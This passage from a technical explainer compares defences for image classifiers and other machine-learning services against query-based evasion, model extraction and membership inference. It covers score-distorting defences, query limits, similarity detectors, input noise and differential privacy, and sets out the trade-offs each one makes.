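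On a CIFAR-10 network, 2,500 queries of Square Attack reduced accuracy from 94.78% to 0.09%. With AAA, accuracy under the attack was 80.59%, compared with 67.44% for the best network trained on adversarial examples. Accuracy on ordinary images didn't fall, the average calibration error dropped from 3.52% to 2.46%, and each image took about 14% longer to process. However, individual scores can be far off. When AAA reduces a gap of 5 to 1, the top score can't be higher than 73%, even if the model's original score was 99%.

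Chen and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows about the defence and accepts changes that make the reported gap larger. After 100 queries, this attack reduced accuracy from 81.36% to 57.31%. To counter it, they made a second version of the defence in which the reported gap follows a smooth wave. With this version, accuracy stayed above 76% in the same test.

Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, then weakened both versions with an attack that switches direction whenever it stops making progress. Their own defence, published in February 2026, uses two lines within each interval instead of one. For true gaps between 0 and 6, these are

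upper line: 1.8 + 0.7 · true gap

lower line: 1.8 − 0.3 · true gap

The defence switches between the lines every 0.12 units of the true gap. The table shows an attacker's progress from a gap of 2.9 to 2.6.

| True gap | Line | Reported gap |
|---|---|---|
| 2.9 | upper | 3.83 |
| 2.8 | lower | 0.96 |
| 2.7 | upper | 3.69 |
| 2.6 | lower | 1.02 |

An attacker who wants a smaller reported gap accepts the step to 2.8 and then gets stuck, because 2.7 and 2.6 both have larger reported gaps. Seeking a larger reported gap instead helps only briefly. The attacker then accepts the step from 2.8 to 2.7, but the largest reported gap in the table is at 2.9, where the attacker started.

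Fu and colleagues tested the defences on ImageNet networks, with 2,500 queries per image and a limit of 0.05 on the change to each pixel. The next table gives the percentage of images that WideResNet-50 still classified correctly. The last two attacks sometimes accept a step that looks worse. One does so at a constant rate, and the other does so less often as the attack goes on. The input-noise defence adds random noise to each image before the network classifies it.

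| Version of Square Attack | No defence | Input noise | AAA, first version | AAA, wave version | Dashed Line Defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.6 | 53.3 | 73.4 | 52.4 | 72.3 |
| Switches direction | 5.9 | 55.7 | 22.2 | 36.8 | 71.9 |
| Accepts some worse steps | 36.4 | 53.1 | 70.8 | 55.8 | 64.8 |
| Accepts fewer over time | 58.1 | 56.2 | 61.9 | 55.9 | 60.9 |

The Dashed Line Defense has the best worst-case result in the table, with 60.9% of images still correctly classified. But the attack that produced this result is weak, leaving 58.1% correctly classified even without a defence, and the defence hardly affects it. A stronger attack that is equally insensitive to the defence would fool the network more often. Fu and colleagues also prove that an ordinary attack rarely succeeds, even with unlimited queries, if the original gap is at least 6 and each step changes it only slightly.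 If no step changes the gap by more than 1, their bound on the success rate is about 3%. The ordinary attack fooled the network on 27.7% of images in the experiment, which probably didn't meet both conditions on every image.

Honest users may get very misleading scores. In a two-class model, a true gap of 5.9 gives a score of 99.7%, but the Dashed Line Defense would report a gap of 0.03, or a score of 51%. A fraud investigator who treats 51% and 99% differently would be worse off with these scores than with a bare label.

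*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, from October 2026, bases the false scores on the input as well as the gap. For each query, the provider uses the model's weights to calculate which changes to the image would reduce the true gap. It then looks for scores that would steer an attacker away from those changes, while keeping the top class and limiting the total distortion. On a CIFAR-10 network, Square Attack's success rate within 1,000 queries fell from 99.38% to 30.71% with this defence and to 43.41% with AAA. On a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, the success rate was lower with AAA (26.74%) than with this defence (33.83%).

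This defence also needs stronger tests. The paper tries two adapted attacks on the vision transformer. One averages repeated replies, which can't help because the defence always gives the same reply. The other switches direction. They succeeded on 24.04% and 30.12% of images, less often than the ordinary per-pixel attack, so they don't show what a well-adapted attacker could do. The defence adds about 15% to computing time. Its changes to all the scores added up to 0.58 on average, out of a possible 2, compared with 0.28 for AAA.

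None of the three defences is meant to stop label-only attacks. Chen and colleagues consider such attacks too inefficient to matter because they need thousands of queries. This claim was already doubtful for untargeted attacks with a limit per pixel. RayS needed a median of 328 label queries to fool ResNet-50, with smaller changes than Fu and colleagues allowed. With 2,500 queries, it would probably fool WideResNet-50 on more than half of the images, and the Dashed Line Defense couldn't prevent this because it doesn't change the labels. The 60.9% in the table is therefore probably too high for an attacker who can ignore the scores.

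Similar defences exist against extraction. In 2018, Lee, Edwards and colleagues proposed the reverse sigmoid, which distorts the scores so that different logits can produce the same score. An attacker can then no longer convert each score into one equation. In 2019, Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz proposed prediction poisoning, which chooses scores that would push the weights of the attacker's copy in a direction as different as possible from the one the true scores would give.

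If a defence leaves the top class unchanged, an attacker can discard the scores and train a copy of the model on the labels. Such a defence therefore protects the model no better than returning only labels would.

### Making queries scarce

Attacks with labels alone usually need more queries, which gives a provider more chances to stop them. Suppose a service allows each account 1,000 queries a day. Copying one of the softmax regressions that Tramèr and colleagues tested took about 260 queries with scores, so the attacker would finish on the first day. With labels alone, it took about 26,000 queries, or 26 days at this limit. In that time the provider could retrain the model or notice the unusual traffic.

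Attacks that need more queries also cost more. Checking 1,000 people with the boundary search that Choquette-Choo and colleagues used for membership inference would cost about $250, compared with 10 cents for an attack that uses one score per person. Neither amount would stop a determined attacker, and attackers who can train good surrogate models can avoid the extra query cost by using one-query attacks such as OSLO.

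Choquette-Choo and colleagues doubt that query limits are a suitable defence, because an attacker can open many accounts (a Sybil attack). With 26 accounts, copying the softmax regression from labels would again take one day. The strength of a per-account limit therefore depends on the checks on new accounts, such as asking for a phone number or a payment card. But many honest customers need a high limit, and a bank that scores a million transactions a day, for example, could hide an extraction attack in its normal traffic.

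A provider can also look for queries that resemble each other. Evasion attacks send many slightly different versions of one image, and bisection sends inputs that get closer together. Blacklight, a detector that Li, Shan and colleagues published in 2020, calculates a set of short fingerprints for each image and flags an image that shares many of them with an earlier one. It compares queries across all accounts, so spreading an attack over several accounts doesn't hide it.

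Feng, Hooda and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure Against Black-box Attacks*, found a way to evade Blacklight and similar detectors. Their attacks use rejections to learn how different two queries must be to avoid detection, then adjust their steps and random probes to stay above that threshold. On several datasets, this raised success rates from almost zero to almost 100%. Spacing out the queries does make each one less informative. For example, an attacker who has to keep inputs at least 0.1 apart can't use bisection along a single line to find the boundary to within 0.001.

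Similarity detectors also work poorly against some extraction attacks, because the queries look no more alike than those of ordinary customers. Tramèr and colleagues could solve for the weights of a logistic regression using random inputs, and *Knockoff Nets* used unrelated photographs.

*Breaking High Confidence* (2026) describes an attack that uses a commercial face comparison service's scores to impersonate people. It calls hiding the scores from clients a straightforward solution but perhaps not a fundamental one, because developers of the service, or of software built on it, could still see the raw replies.

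### Noise that also changes labels

The proof about unchanged labels doesn't apply to defences that sometimes change the label, such as adding random noise to each input. If the toy classifier added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, points far from the boundary would almost always keep their labels. But at a distance of 0.05 from the boundary, about 31% of replies would have the wrong label, which would interfere with the last steps of a bisection.

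The attacker can repeat the query and take a majority vote. With 25 repetitions at that distance, the vote would be right about 98% of the time. In this example, the attacker therefore needs many more queries because of the noise but can still get the information. A provider could stop identical queries from averaging out the noise by deriving it from the input, as MemGuard does, but the attacker could then send slightly different copies of the input.

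For a deep network, noise may also offer some lasting protection. The majority vote over noisy copies is itself a classifier, and its boundary can be farther from a given image than the original network's. Cohen and colleagues proved a minimum for this distance. But a service that classifies only one noisy copy per query doesn't give honest users the benefit of the vote. In the tests by Fu and colleagues, the higher noise level caused errors on 2.5% to 4.3% of the images that the networks classified correctly without it. They tested this defence only against Square Attack, so its effect on label-only attacks remains an open question.

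### Training with differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any single record can influence the trained model. During training, the developer caps the effect of each record on every update of the weights and adds random noise to the update. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record, and let M be any set of possible models. The training is differentially private if

P(training on D gives a model in M) ≤ e^ε · P(training on D′ gives a model in M) + δ

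Here ε measures how much the two probabilities may differ, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. The condition must also hold with D and D′ swapped.

The guarantee covers every form of reply, because the provider calculates all replies from the trained model. If the model reveals little about whether a record was in the data, then neither its logits nor its labels can reveal more, however many queries the attacker sends. With δ = 0, it puts a direct limit on membership inference:

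true-positive rate ≤ e^ε · false-positive rate

With differential privacy at ε = 1, no attack can find more than 2.7% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%. OSLO found 18.9% at that rate on a CIFAR-100 model without this protection. At ε = 5, the guarantee would allow an attack to find over 99% of members at the same false-positive rate.

Strong privacy guarantees reduce a model's accuracy. Choquette-Choo and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 models on 2,500 images and found that differentially private models matched the accuracy of undefended ones only when ε was above 100, where the formal guarantee is close to meaningless. Stricter settings prevented membership inference, but the models learned too little from the data and their test accuracy fell sharply. The only other method that consistently worked was a strong penalty on large weights, which had the same drawback. With most other ways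 of reducing overfitting, even the gap attack was right at least 60% of the time.

Accuracy fell much less, and only slightly, when they pre-trained the model on CIFAR-100 images and then used differential privacy only for training on the private images. This gave the best balance between privacy and accuracy in their tests, but it requires public data that is similar enough to be useful. Where no such data is available, they found that dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, gave a better balance than differential privacy. However, dropout has no formal privacy guarantee, and only differential privacy and the strong weight penalty also protected unusual records, which are the easiest to identify.

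The guarantee covers single records, so it weakens when one person contributes many. If a face recognition model is trained with ε = 1 on ten photographs of someone, the guarantee for all ten together is only ε = 10. This matters for model inversion, which reconstructs a face from what the model has learned about the person as a whole.

Differential privacy protects the training records that membership inference targets, but it doesn't prevent extraction, which targets the model itself. Tramèr and colleagues illustrate this with a training method that ignores the data and sets every weight to zero. The method is perfectly private because no record affects the result, yet an attacker can recover the weights with a few score queries. Similarly, if the toy classifier's weights of 3, 4 and −5 had come from differentially private training, three exact scores would still reveal them.

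Tramèr and colleagues suggest protecting the weights directly, so that no query lets an attacker tell apart models with nearly the same weights. They leave open how this would work and how much privacy it would need. A service using this defence would have to blur its replies enough to hide small differences between models, and customers would get these replies too.
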